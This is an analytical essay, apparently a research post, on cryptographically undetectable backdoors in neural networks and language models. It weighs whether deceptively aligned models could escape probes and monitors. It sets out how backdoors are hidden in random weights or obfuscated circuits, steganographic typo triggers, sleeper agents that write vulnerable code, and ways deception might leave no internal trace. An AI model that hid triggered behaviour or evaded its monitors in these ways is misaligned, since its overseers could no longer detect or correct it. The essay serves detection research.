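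To reach this strength, the researchers had to make κ far smaller than the theorem allows. With n = 100, m = 10 and κ = 10⁻⁹, the expected number of equally good lists in an honest matrix is about 10⁻⁶⁰. An inspector with unlimited computing power could search for such a list and, on finding one, conclude that it was planted. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that planted and honest matrices are no longer statistically close in this range. They think efficient inspectors plausibly still could not tell the matrices apart, but leave this question open. A standard test found nothing unusual in the rows of a planted matrix with m = 30, although this is again only one test.

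So the measured strength and the statistical guarantee belong to different versions of the backdoor. At these sizes, hiding the backdoor from inspectors with unlimited computing power requires a much weaker key, so a supplier who wants the strongest key has to rely on inspectors having limited computing power.

### Fully trained language models

The constructions differ in which models they apply to and in what their keys can do.

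| Backdoor | Models | What the key holder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Any classifier, with an added signature-checker | Choose the answer |
| Fourier features | One hidden layer with untrained cosine features | Reverse the answer |
| Sparse PCA | One hidden layer with untrained ReLU features | Turn "no" into "yes" |
| Compressing first layer | Deep networks with an untrained first layer | Change the input but keep the output |

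Only the last three backdoors hide in random weights, and none of them covers a fully trained language model with complex conditional behaviour. A sleeper agent recognises a year, works out whether it is writing code, and then inserts a vulnerability that fits the program. Reversing a yes-or-no answer requires none of these steps. Collins and colleagues also note that the Fourier-feature backdoor assumes inputs to which a list of fractions can meaningfully be added, but a language model's user types words and cannot add such a list.

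The proof of undetectability would partly carry over to a language model. Suppose a supplier filled the model with patterned random weights of the Fourier-feature kind and then trained all of them honestly. An efficient inspector who could distinguish the finished model from a clean one could again be used to recognise the pattern in the original random numbers, so no such inspector should exist. But the proof that the key works depends on the first layer staying as the supplier drew it. Training a language model changes all its weights, so the key might no longer work afterwards. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest looking for backdoors that begin in the random starting weights and survive full training, but their constructions do not show that such backdoors are possible.

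A supplier could instead train the conditional behaviour in directly, as Anthropic did, but this would change more than the random numbers, so the argument that protects the random-weight backdoors would no longer apply. Researchers working on more practical models have so far had to settle for other guarantees. Bogdanov and colleagues mention two constructions from 2026 for image classifiers, including the sparse-PCA backdoor by Choudhary and colleagues. The undetectability of these constructions is computational or only experimental. The obfuscation-based constructions extend to language models, but not to ordinary ones.

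## Detecting a trigger at runtime, and how obfuscation can prevent it

Anthropic's probes classify prompts at runtime, whereas the 2022 theorems are about checking a model for backdoors in advance. The probes' near-perfect accuracy therefore doesn't contradict the theorems, which give no reason to expect the probes to fail.

The theory that does apply to the probes' task comes from ARC. Christiano and colleagues study a defender who sees the whole model and one input, and must decide whether the input is the trigger. Success would often be enough to defend against the backdoor. If an attacker has only one chance to tamper with a model, a monitor that recognises every trigger as it arrives makes the backdoor useless, even if nobody finds out it exists.

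### ARC's game

The game uses a class F of functions that take n bits as input and answer 0 or 1. ARC thinks of this as reading a model's output one bit at a time. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker picks a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A random draw from D determines the trigger x*.
3. The attacker, who now knows x*, picks a backdoored function f* from F. It must disagree with f at x*, but it may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
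4. The defender receives either f with a fresh random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The defender also gets random inputs from D, along with the received function's outputs on them. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance. Guessing wins half the time, so a defense is judged by how much more often it wins against the worst possible attacker. In the comparison with deceptive alignment, f is a model that cooperates everywhere, f* is the deceptive model, and D is the training distribution.

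Without the random draw in step 2, the defender could generally do no better than guess. An attacker who could choose the trigger would take two functions that agree almost everywhere, pick an input on which they disagree, and toss a coin to decide which function to call the original. The defender could not infer the result of the toss from the functions.

It also matters that the attacker chooses f before seeing x*. Suppose F contains one function for each input, which returns 1 on that input and 0 on all others. If the attacker saw x* first, it could choose the f that returns 1 at x* and an f* that returns 1 at some unrelated input. The defender would then almost always receive a function and an input on which it returns 0, whether or not that input was the trigger. When the attacker has to choose f first, f almost certainly returns 0 at x*, so the attacker has to pick the f* that returns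 1 there. The defender can then win by flagging any input on which the function returns 1.

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) studies a related contest between attackers and defenders in which the attacker can choose specific inputs. It notes that ARC's attacker has more control in other respects but no influence over the trigger.

### What a defender with unlimited time can do

In their first theorem, Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with a probability approaching 1 if and only if ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension of F.

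The VC dimension measures how flexible a class of functions is. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling those inputs with 0s and 1s, it contains a function that produces exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Functions that output 1 for every number above some threshold and 0 for every number below it can label any single number either way, but they cannot label the smaller of two numbers 1 and the larger 0, so their VC dimension is 1. Functions that output 1 only inside at most two separate intervals can label four numbers in every possible way, but labelling five numbers 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 would take three intervals, so their VC dimension is 4. ARC says the VC dimension of neural networks is similar to their number of parameters.

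A more flexible function class F helps the attacker, because on a shattered set the attacker can flip a function's output at any one point and get another function in F that is no more unusual than the original. Christiano and colleagues use this to show that there is an attacker against which no defender's chance of winning exceeds the larger of 1 − (d − 1)ε/2 and one half. With d = 101 and ε = 0.01, the limit is one half, so no defender can do better than random guessing.

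They also give a method, which ARC calls "distillation plus ensembling", that wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε. Distillation means training a new model to imitate an existing one, and ensembling means combining several models' outputs by vote.

Here is an example with the two-interval functions, where all numbers between 0 and 1 are equally likely inputs. The original function answers 1 from 0.3 to 0.6. The random draw makes 0.9004 the trigger, and ε is 0.001, so the attacker picks a function that also answers 1 from 0.900 to 0.901. The defender receives this function with the input 0.9004, and does the following:

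1. Draw 200 random inputs and record the received function's answers.
2. Fit a new function to these answers, using as few intervals as possible and making them as narrow as possible.
3. Check whether the new function agrees with the received one at 0.9004.
4. Do this 101 times with fresh random inputs, and flag 0.9004 if most of the new functions disagree with the received one.

The chance that all 200 random inputs miss the planted interval is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. A new function fitted to such a sample learns only the interval from roughly 0.3 to 0.6. It returns 0 at 0.9004, where the received function returns 1, so its vote is to flag the input. The other 18% of the new functions are fitted to samples that include a point from the planted interval and may reproduce it, so relying on a single one would be risky. But the chance that most of the 101 samples include such a point is less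 than one in a billion.

The number of random inputs is a compromise. With 10,000 of them instead of 200, about 98% of the new functions would have learned enough of the planted interval to answer 1 at 0.9004, and the vote would fail to flag the trigger. With very few, the new functions would imitate the received function poorly and disagree with it on harmless inputs. At 200, the new functions err mainly just inside the ends of the real interval, and the majority misjudges only about 0.7% of ordinary inputs. The defender wins about 99% of the time in this example, compared with the general guarantee of 94% for d = 4 and ε = 0.001.

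For large networks, the guarantee is much less useful. If d is a billion, the defence is guaranteed to beat guessing only when the backdoor affects fewer than one input in 30 billion, and each new model needs at least six billion samples. The learning method used in the proof also takes exponential time. ARC still considers the result worth having, because a slow defence may have a fast approximation that works well, much as gradient descent stands in for an ideal learner. ARC also notes that bounds based on VC dimension are notoriously pessimistic for neural networks. If training does better in practice than these bounds imply, a defence built on training should too.

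### Why the defence may not work on a deceptive model

The theorem seems encouraging for anyone worried about deceptive alignment, because a deceptive model can survive training only if it rarely defects there. Suppose a network has about d parameters and about d training examples. A model that defected on a fraction ε = 10/d of inputs would then defect about ten times in training. ARC concludes that a deceptive model that survives training probably has an ε that is small compared with 1/d, which is the condition for a successful defence. If ε were 1/d, the model would defect only about once in training, but the guarantee of 1 − 15dε would be empty.

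ARC nevertheless doubts that distillation plus ensembling would catch a deceptive model. In the example, the new functions answered correctly at 0.9004 because the trigger was a random number and nothing in their training made it special. A deceptive model's trigger instead depends on the model's reasoning about whether it is still in training, and another model trained on similar data could reason the same way.

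Training a new model from scratch might also recreate whatever made the first one deceptive. If most of the new models became deceptive too, they could defect on the same input as the original, in which case they would agree with it and the vote would clear the input. Voting only removes errors that affect a minority of the models, such as those caused by an unlucky sample.

Christiano and colleagues also describe a method that does not retrain anything. The defender picks a function h at random from F, with a probability proportional to

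P(h) × exp(−m × disagreement),

where P(h) is a weight fixed in advance, "disagreement" is the fraction of inputs on which h and the received function differ, and m controls how strongly the choice favours close neighbours. The defender flags the input if h and the received function disagree on it. The reasoning is that the received function is known to be nearly right overall but might be wrong at any one point, so a typical neighbour is a better guide to that point than the function itself. With suitable weights P(h), the guarantee is weaker than that of the voting method only by a logarithmic factor.

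In practice, a defender might approximate this by making small random changes to the model's weights. Christiano and colleagues think this is more likely than retraining to catch real backdoors. They hope it might even detect anomalies in the original function, which would matter if no clean original ever existed.

Both methods are forms of regularisation, which means preferring a more "normal" function to a strange one that fits slightly better. ARC's more general worry is that many kinds of regularisation may favour deception, because working out what will serve a goal and then doing it is a very general strategy. The comparison with neighbouring functions would then make the deceptive answer look normal.

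### Defences that examine how a function reached its answer

Anthropic's probes measure a sleeper agent's internal activations as it processes the prompt. They don't compare the model with retrained copies or neighbouring models, so neither these doubts about regularisation nor the guarantee applies to them.

Christiano and colleagues prove one result about a defence that uses the model's internals. It concerns decision trees, which check one bit of the input at a time and branch on the result until they reach a leaf containing the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, each new check halves the share of inputs that follow a path, so a leaf 17 checks deep receives only one input in 131,072. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, the leaves at least that deep together receive less than 1% of inputs.

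A backdoor that affects very few inputs needs many checks to single them out, so the trigger almost always reaches a deep leaf of the backdoored tree. The defender can flag every input that reaches a leaf 17 or more checks deep. If the backdoor affects fewer than one input in ten billion, this catches at least 99% of triggers and raises false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. Flagging an input this way takes no longer than running the tree once, and the defender doesn't have to train anything or try any other input.

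Christiano and colleagues call such a defence "mechanistic", because it uses the mechanism that produced the answer. They expect mechanistic defences to carry over to deceptive alignment better than retraining would. A deceptive model must have some mechanism for concluding whether it is in training, and a detector that recognised this mechanism at work would not need the trigger to be random. The defection probes seem to do something like this for sleeper agents, since the feature they pick up appears when the model is about to defect. But the probes come with no proof, and few mechanistic defences have one.

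An example by Thomas Read shows how a mechanistic defence can fail. It starts with a formula that outputs 1 if the last two bits of its input are both 1. A backdoored version gives a different answer on a single input, in which every bit is 1 except the last. The obvious way to write this version includes a part that checks whether all the earlier bits are 1. That part almost never activates on random inputs, so a defender could watch for it. Read found an equivalent formula that spreads the check over many gates. At each gate, every combination of input values occurs on at least one in eight random inputs, so nothing unusual happens at any single gate when the trigger arrives.

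Simplifying Read's formula would expose the check again, and Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defence for formulas could start with this step. An attacker would therefore want a program that nobody can feasibly simplify this way.

### Hiding a change at a single input

Christiano and colleagues' second theorem shows that such programs would defeat every efficient defender if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Here F consists of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. ARC describes such circuits as essentially as expressive as neural networks.

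Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites programs so that, if two programs have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient observer can tell their rewritten versions apart. For example, one program might compute (x + 1)² and another x² + 2x + 1, which always gives the same result. If the smaller program is padded with useless steps to make the sizes equal, someone who receives a rewritten version of one of them cannot feasibly work out which it was. The guarantee covers only which of several equivalent programs was rewritten, so other facts about the program may still be exposed. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai constructed such an obfuscator in 2021 from well-studied cryptographic assumptions.

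The other tool is a puncturable pseudorandom function. A pseudorandom function uses a secret key K to turn any input into an output, here a single bit. Anyone with the key can compute these bits, but to everyone else they look like independent coin flips. If the function is puncturable, the key's owner can also choose any input and make a punctured key that gives the correct bit for every other input. To someone with only the punctured key, the bit at the chosen input still looks like a coin flip.

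The attacker's original function is an obfuscated program that computes the pseudorandom function with its full key. Once the attacker knows the trigger, it writes a second program that uses a key punctured at the trigger and separately stores the opposite of the correct answer for that input. The attacker obfuscates this program to produce the backdoored function, which differs from the original only at the trigger, one of 2ⁿ possible inputs.

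The proof compares these two programs with a third, which exists only for the sake of the argument:

| Program before obfuscation | On ordinary inputs | At the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Uses the full key | Uses the full key |
| Intermediate | Uses the punctured key | Returns the correct bit, stored |
| Backdoored | Uses the punctured key | Returns the opposite bit, stored |

Suppose the defender holds the original program and a random input. The proof turns this into the backdoored program and its trigger through three changes, none of which an efficient defender could notice:

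1. Replace the random input with the trigger. The trigger is also a random input, and the original program does not depend on it, so this changes nothing.
2. Replace the original program with the intermediate one. They give the same answer on every input, so their obfuscated versions are computationally indistinguishable.
3. Replace the correct stored bit with its opposite. Someone who could tell the difference could use the punctured key to work out the pseudorandom function's bit at the trigger, which puncturing makes infeasible.

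Since each change gives the defender at most a negligible advantage, so do all three together. Cryptographers call this a hybrid argument.

The theorem also covers linear probes. The defender has the whole circuit and the trigger, so it can compute every value inside the circuit as it runs. A probe is an efficient computation on those values, so no probe can recognise this trigger, and neither can a larger network trained on them. Static detection fails too, because a defender who could recognise the backdoored program without looking at an input could win the game by ignoring the input.

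A defender with unlimited computing power would win almost every time. A class whose functions each take b bits to describe contains at most 2ᵇ functions, so its VC dimension is at most b. Even if a circuit with 128-bit inputs took a billion billion bits to describe, the first theorem would put the defender's chance of failure below one in 10¹⁹. The model and the input contain enough information to expose the trigger, but no efficient defender can extract it.

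The construction depends on an original function whose output at each input looks like a coin flip to anyone without the key, so a wrong output looks no different from a right one. If the original always returned 0, the backdoored function would have to return 1 at the trigger, and the defender could flag every 1. People who monitor a real model can sometimes detect a trigger in a similar way, because they can recognise some bad outputs. For example, a programmer who reads the output of a triggered sleeper agent might notice that the code is open to SQL injection. The theorem is more relevant to bad behaviour that a reviewer cannot tell from good behaviour.

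It also requires an attacker who chooses the backdoored function directly, which, as Kaneko points out, someone who only poisons training data never does.

A defender who had the attacker's full key could detect the backdoor at once by computing the correct bit for the received input and comparing it with the program's answer. ARC sees a possible parallel with deceptive alignment, since the developers of a deceptive model could have observed its entire training process. That record might help them detect the deception, much as the key would help the defender, even if the finished model were impossible to understand. ARC proposes studying versions of the game in which the defender can see the attacker's computation, but it has no theorem about them yet.

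### Obfuscated neural networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, by Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues, uses obfuscation to prevent static detection. Its constructions start from any trained network, whereas ARC's starts from a pseudorandom function.

An honest supplier in this setting trains a network in the usual way and converts it into a Boolean circuit, rounding the inputs to a fixed number of bits. The supplier then obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a neural network for the customer. A dishonest supplier does the same but adds a backdoor to the circuit just before obfuscating it.

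The backdoor relies on a pseudorandom generator G, which stretches a short random seed into a random-looking string twice as long. The supplier chooses a secret seed and stores only the stretched string in the circuit. The circuit applies G to some of the least significant bits of each input and compares the result with the stored string. If the two match, and other low-order bits contain a valid digital signature of the rest of the input, the circuit gives the answer the supplier wants. Otherwise it answers normally.

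An efficient inspector cannot find this backdoor. Suppose the supplier had stored a truly random string instead of an output of G. The inspector could not tell the difference, because G's outputs look random. But with 128-bit seeds, G can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, so a truly random string almost certainly has no seed. No input could then pass the test, and the circuit would always give the same answers as the honest one. Obfuscation makes two circuits that always give the same answers indistinguishable, so the inspector could not tell the random-string version from the honest network, and therefore cannot tell the backdoored network from the honest one either. Without obfuscation, the inspector could see that the circuit contained a test, but not whether any input could pass it.

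Language models need a different trigger, because text has no least significant bits to alter. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that the supplier has a steganographic function, a way of hiding a message inside innocent-looking text. They give the example of a pattern of typos, where a correctly spelled word stands for 0 and a misspelled one for 1. The delivered model contains both an honest language model and a malicious one, and the malicious one takes over when the prompt contains the secret seed.

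This backdoor is much closer to a sleeper agent than the backdoors hidden in random weights are. The malicious model can be any language model, including one that writes vulnerable code to suit each request. But Kalavasis and colleagues do not use signatures for language models as they do for classifiers, so anyone who extracted the seed from one triggered prompt could hide it in others.

The theorem by Kalavasis and colleagues doesn't cover runtime detection. A monitor given a triggered prompt could, for example, correct the prompt's typos, run the model again and see whether the answer changed. They mention correcting typos with a second language model as a possible defence, but expect that modified attacks could get around it.

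The main objection is that the honest supplier's models must also contain obfuscated circuits. Bogdanov and colleagues note that this makes those models more contrived than the networks in their own construction. Kalavasis and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that companies have good reasons to scramble a model before releasing it, such as protecting trade secrets and private training data. They compare this to Microsoft distributing Office as machine code without the source code.

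The defence would work if suppliers routinely obfuscated their models. As long as most do not, an obfuscated network stands out whether or not it has a backdoor, and a cautious customer could refuse it for that reason alone. Machine code also conceals far less than the proof requires, since skilled programmers can often work out what it does.

ARC's second theorem has the same limitation, because the original function in its construction is also an obfuscated program. ARC lets the attacker choose the original function as a worst-case assumption, because we may not be able to assume much about the internals of a robustly aligned model. If we could assume such a model wouldn't be obfuscated, a defender could beat this particular attacker by flagging every obfuscated program.

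A further obstacle is that these constructions are inefficient and "far from practical", according to Bogdanov and colleagues. Kalavasis and colleagues call their own constructions purely theoretical. They leave open whether more efficient, heuristic ways of scrambling a program could replace indistinguishability obfuscation, and whether a weaker cryptographic tool would be enough for a proof.

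## Whether ordinary training could produce a hard-to-detect backdoor

People designed all the backdoors that come with a proof of undetectability. A deceptively aligned model would have no designer, so the proofs matter for it only if ordinary training could arrive at something similar. It helps to separate two claims:

- Every backdoor is efficiently detectable.
- Deception that arises in training will probably be detectable.

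If their cryptographic assumptions hold, the constructions refute the first claim, but they don't refute the second, because proving that undetectable backdoors can exist doesn't show how often they occur. The theorems would hold whether probes caught 99% of naturally deceptive models or 1%.

A similar gap exists in learning theory. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents a theorem about a class of small two-layer threshold networks. Under lattice assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn every network in the class from examples, even if it may use any efficient method of prediction. The proof shows that a successful learner could break an encryption scheme. Neural networks nevertheless learn a great deal in practice, so the theorem would have been a poor forecast of deep learning. As the work points out, the theorem applies when nothing is assumed about the data, and it does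 not imply that practical networks are unlearnable.

To forecast deception, researchers would need to work out which networks gradient descent tends to find among the many that fit the training data. Nobody has a theory that does this for language models.

### What the probe results do to a 50% prior

Anthropic's probes may have worked so well because the salience of the signal is intrinsic to deception, or because it is an artefact of how Anthropic inserted the backdoors. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the first explanation after the probes have succeeded:

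P(intrinsic | success) = P(success | intrinsic) × P(intrinsic) / P(success).

Suppose someone starts at 50% for each explanation. If salience is intrinsic, the probes should succeed on sleeper agents, say with a probability of 95%. If it is an artefact, they should succeed on sleeper agents too, because those are the models with the artefact, so the probability is again 95%. The rule gives

0.95 × 0.5 / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5) = 0.5.

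Near-perfect accuracy in detecting implanted backdoors is equally likely under both explanations, so someone who gave one of them a 20% chance before seeing the result would still give it 20%.

An experiment can only change these numbers if the two explanations predict different results. Suppose researchers implanted the same behaviour in ten very different ways and ran the same probe on each model. If salience is intrinsic, the probe should have a 95% chance of working on each model. If it is an artefact, some methods will produce it and others won't, so suppose the chance is 60%. The table starts from 50% and treats the ten results as independent.

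| Successes out of 10 | Chance if intrinsic | Chance if artefact | Updated probability of intrinsic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 0.6% | 99% |
| 9 | 32% | 4% | 89% |
| 8 | 7% | 12% | 38% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 25% | 0.4% |

The probes failed two times out of ten, which counts against the intrinsic explanation, under which they should almost never fail.

The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If the ten methods were minor variations on one kind of fine-tuning, the probe would tend to succeed on all of them or none. Ten successes would then provide little more evidence than one, which raises a 50% probability only to 61%. The existing comparisons of insertion methods have this weakness, and most of them tested detectors other than the probe.

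It is also unclear whether sleeper agents deceive anyone in the relevant sense. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, all at Google DeepMind, adapt a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect deceives passively, through the shape of its body. An opossum that plays dead reacts to a threat, but by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will believe. Smith and colleagues want detectors for the poker player's kind of deception, and they ask whether a sleeper agent is closer to the opossum. It may have learned to respond to a cue without aiming to make anyone believe anything.

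If so, the intrinsic explanation doesn't clearly predict that probes will work on sleeper agents, since a reflex may lack whatever strategic deception contains. If the probes had a 70% chance of working under the intrinsic explanation, rather than 95%, and still had a 95% chance under the artefact explanation, their success would be slight evidence for an artefact. It would lower the probability of the intrinsic explanation from 50% to about 42%.

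Probes caught a released Llama model deceiving even though nothing had been implanted in it, which is better evidence for the intrinsic explanation. But Smith and colleagues object that scenarios like that study's may only make a model play a part. In the insider-trading scenario, the prompt gives the model an elaborate persona as a trading bot called Alpha. A probe that detects the model playing a dishonest character might not detect a model trying to mislead its developers.

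Such cases are hard to label correctly. In one test, the prompt asked for a single letter in answer to a question on a hazardous subject, and added that a wrong answer would prevent harm. Google's Gemma 3 gave a wrong letter, which would count as deception, but often went on to explain that it was trying to frustrate the user's plan. Smith and colleagues think it was probably compromising between refusing and following the instruction. They argue that researchers have too few clear examples of strategic deception to find out whether probes would fail on it, so nobody can yet run the experiment that would bear most directly on the question.

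### Gradient descent and cryptographic functions

The constructions may provide little evidence about trained models. Bogdanov and colleagues explain that nearly all known cryptographic systems do exact arithmetic in rigid structures, where a minor change can destroy the security. Less rigid designs are almost always insecure. Neural networks can't easily express this kind of arithmetic, and neither can any other model suited to learning from noisy data.

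Gradient descent is poor at learning parity, the odd-or-even check in the checksum backdoor, even though ordinary algebra can recover it from examples. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks to compute the parity of a randomly chosen subset of the input's bits. The networks were large enough to represent any parity, but they learned less as the inputs grew longer. With inputs of about 30 bits, they did no better than guessing after a reasonable amount of training.

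Gradient descent improves a network by small steps, so it needs some sign that it is getting closer. Parities give none, because any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs. A network that had found 29 of the 30 relevant bits would score the same as one that tossed a coin. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turn this into a bound on how much the gradient depends on which parity is the right one:

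variance of the gradient ≤ G² / 2^d,

where d is the number of bits and G measures how strongly the network's output responds to its weights. For d = 30, the part of the gradient that carries information about the secret subset is typically no larger than G/32,768. For d = 128, it is at most about G/10¹⁹, which is smaller than the rounding errors in standard computer arithmetic. The bound applies to every architecture, so a deeper or wider network would not help.

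A similar bound holds for functions that rise and fall periodically along a hidden direction. The Fourier-feature backdoor depends on this kind of structure, so gradient descent would be very unlikely to find such a key by itself. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends this type of argument to a broader class of functions and connects it to Learning With Errors, the lattice problem behind that backdoor.

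These bounds are averages over many possible secrets, so they don't rule out that a particular parity is easy to learn. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, ruled this out for long parities and networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained by gradient descent with a little random noise. They proved that training fails on any fixed parity over enough bits, including the parity of the whole input, unless it runs for exponentially many steps. The gradients are so small almost everywhere that the noise dominates and the weights move at random. The failure comes from the training, since a network with one more hidden unit than there are relevant bits could compute the parity exactly. Because the proof's constants are large, it covers only parities of well over a thousand bits with typical settings and a million training steps, whereas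 the experiment had already failed at 30.

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) gives another view of the same failure, for a tree-shaped type of network. When the network has "halfway" learned the parity of n bits, the error can still fall along some path, so training has not reached a dead end. But the path is extremely flat at first, and it gets flatter as n grows.

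The pseudorandom functions in ARC's construction are even harder to learn. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) explains that no efficient algorithm can learn them, even if it can query them on inputs of its choice. The survey also describes Moni Naor and Omer Reingold's result that circuits only five layers deep can compute pseudorandom functions if factoring certain large numbers is infeasible. So a fairly shallow network can contain a function that no feasible amount of training on examples would teach it.

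However, *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that stochastic gradient descent can learn parities if someone sets the network's initial weights carefully enough. Shoshani and Shamir call the networks behind results of this kind contrived, since the initial weights in effect contain a program for doing the algebra. These exceptions give little reason to expect ordinary training to produce cryptography.

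Another exception is more relevant to language models. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, studied a one-layer transformer that writes out intermediate results. The transformer can learn a parity in a single update if it is given the correct intermediate results during training, whereas any gradient-based method needs many steps without that feedback. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) similarly derives a much better guarantee for parity when the model computes it step by step.

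A model that can reason in steps may therefore be able to apply a rule it could never have learned by gradient descent from questions and answers alone. The methods for checking digital signatures are public, and a capable model could follow one or write a program that does. To use a valid signature as a trigger, the model would have to check it in its written reasoning or in a program it runs, where a monitor could look for the check.

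All these results are about learning a particular function that somebody else has fixed. They make it very unlikely that training would reproduce a given cryptographic construction. But they don't show that the networks training does produce are easy to inspect, because a model's deception could depend on any hidden condition and wouldn't have to match anyone's secret function.

### Who would hold the key, and what it would do

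A cryptographic backdoor needs someone outside the model to hold the secret key, and a model that became deceptive in training has no one to do this. If the model stored the key itself, an inspector with white-box access would have it too, though it might be hard to recognise.

Another copy of the model could not hide the key in its weights, because identical copies have identical weights and an inspector who has one copy has them all. The copies would have to create a key after training and keep it somewhere else, such as in a file, which would be an ordinary computer-security problem and might leave evidence. A model could avoid this problem by waiting for an event instead of a message, as in the thought experiment about the factors of RSA-2048.

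The keys to the random-weight backdoors can only change a yes-or-no answer or produce a collision, in which two inputs get nearly the same output. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether stronger forms of control are possible. A deceptive model, by contrast, would have to recognise an opportunity, choose a course of action and perhaps keep to it over many steps. The obfuscated language models come closest to this because they can hide a complete malicious model, but their builder must already have that model.

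These differences make it hard to see how training could produce a backdoor with a proof of undetectability. It would be a mistake to conclude that whatever training does produce must be visible to a probe, because a model needs nothing like cryptography to defeat a linear probe. Suppose a model has two internal features, each either 0 or 1, and it is about to defect exactly when they differ:

| First feature | Second feature | About to defect |
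|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 1 | No |
| 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | Yes |

If the probe is given only these two numbers, no direction and threshold separate the dangerous rows from the harmless ones. The pattern is a parity of two bits, which gradient descent learns easily. A slightly more complicated detector would easily find it if someone had labelled examples to train it on. Many signals could fall between the very prominent feature in the sleeper agents and a backdoor that no efficient inspector can find, and some detectors would find them while others missed them.

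### Hardness that nobody designed

ARC argues that obfuscation is worth taking seriously because trained networks are already opaque in an informal sense. An inspector might therefore miss a hidden condition in an ordinary network for much the same practical reason as in an obfuscated one, even though no theorem proves that it is hard to find in the ordinary network.

One reply is that being opaque to people is a much weaker property than being opaque to every efficient algorithm. Anthropic's probes worked even though nobody could explain how the sleeper agents computed their answers. The probes needed only a direction along which the model's activations differed between two groups of prompts. This reply is convincing for conditions that a model represents simply and consistently, but we don't know whether deceptive models would represent the relevant conditions that way.

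Bogdanov and colleagues give a more formal version of the worry. The first layer of their networks compresses data with a random matrix, a standard technique called the Johnson–Lindenstrauss transform. Under the same lattice assumptions, these networks contain collisions that no efficient algorithm can find, even when nobody has planted a key. The researchers consider it remarkable that such a natural building block has cryptographic hardness, since people normally have to design such hardness with great care.

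Other natural components might have similar properties. *Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?* (2025) examines a simple network whose output switches back and forth as a weighted sum of its inputs grows. Collisions exist, but they appear to be arranged in a way that often prevents efficient algorithms from finding them. The evidence is a geometric argument from statistical physics, which is weaker than a proof that finding collisions would solve a lattice problem. The paper leaves more complex networks to future work.

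This weakens the argument from rigidity. Cryptographic hardness can arise in a network without anyone putting it there, so we can't assume that honest training always produces networks whose behaviour efficient tests can fully explore. But in Bogdanov and colleagues' case, the hardness comes from the random draw of the first layer, which training doesn't change. If that draw is honest, neither the developer nor the model can find the collisions, so neither can use them to deceive. A deceptive model would need hidden behaviour that it could access itself, which the random matrix doesn't provide.

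### Whether deceiving has to leave a trace

The main argument for optimism applies however a backdoor got into a model. A model that reasons about deceiving someone has to compute what the other party believes, whether anyone is checking, and what to say instead of the truth. None of the cryptographic backdoors involves such reasoning, so a planning model might be easier to catch than a backdoored classifier, at least at runtime.

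Smith and colleagues accept that something must happen inside a model when it deceives, but question whether it has to be the same thing each time. A probe trained on some lies will detect others only if they share a mechanism. Detection would be easiest if every deception activated the same "deception" feature. At the opposite extreme, a model could be just an enormous table of stored answers. Some of the answers might be lies, but the model would look them up in the same way as the true ones.

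Their more realistic example is a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to open a line of attack for another. An opponent could notice the habit and prepare for it. The program may still have no component that represents discovered attacks. It searches through possible moves and finds each discovered attack separately, because that move happens to be good. Similarly, a model could regularly deceive people without any corresponding regular pattern in its internal workings.

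Smith and colleagues don't find this exact mechanism very plausible for language models, and offer it as an existence proof. It shows that deception need not have a common internal cause but, like the cryptographic theorems, it doesn't show how likely the possibility is. The chess program also has to evaluate the position after the attack. Someone who knew where to look could read that evaluation, but finding the right place is difficult without known examples of deception.

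They also point out that the most sophisticated deception in the models available in late 2025 did have a common mechanism, because those models struggled to carry out a complicated plan without writing it down. A monitor could read the plan, but this may stop working if later models can plan more internally, write their reasoning in code, or reason without words. Written plans also make probes harder to assess, since a probe tested only on models that state their intentions may have learned to recognise the statements.

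A related argument, popular among supporters of interpretability (the study of models' internals), is that a deceptive AI can say whatever its overseers want to hear but should find it much harder to fake its own internal processes. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has made a broader case for interpretability, including the hope that it would let developers block misuse systematically instead of finding each weakness by trial. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) says he used to believe interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. He now thinks the argument about deception applies a strict standard to tests of behaviour but not to interpretability.

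Nanda's objections don't depend on a model hiding anything. Networks appear to store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap, and the best tools for separating them make errors. Proving that a model isn't deceptive is also very hard, because a researcher who finds no sign of deception may have missed it. Nanda doesn't expect current approaches of either kind to provide highly reliable safeguards for systems much more intelligent than people, although he is less confident about what automated researchers might discover.

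A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* suggested a way around the problem of absence: if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only the part they understood. Another replied that existing explanations account for perhaps 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models they address. The suggestion is sound in principle but seems far beyond what researchers can do now.

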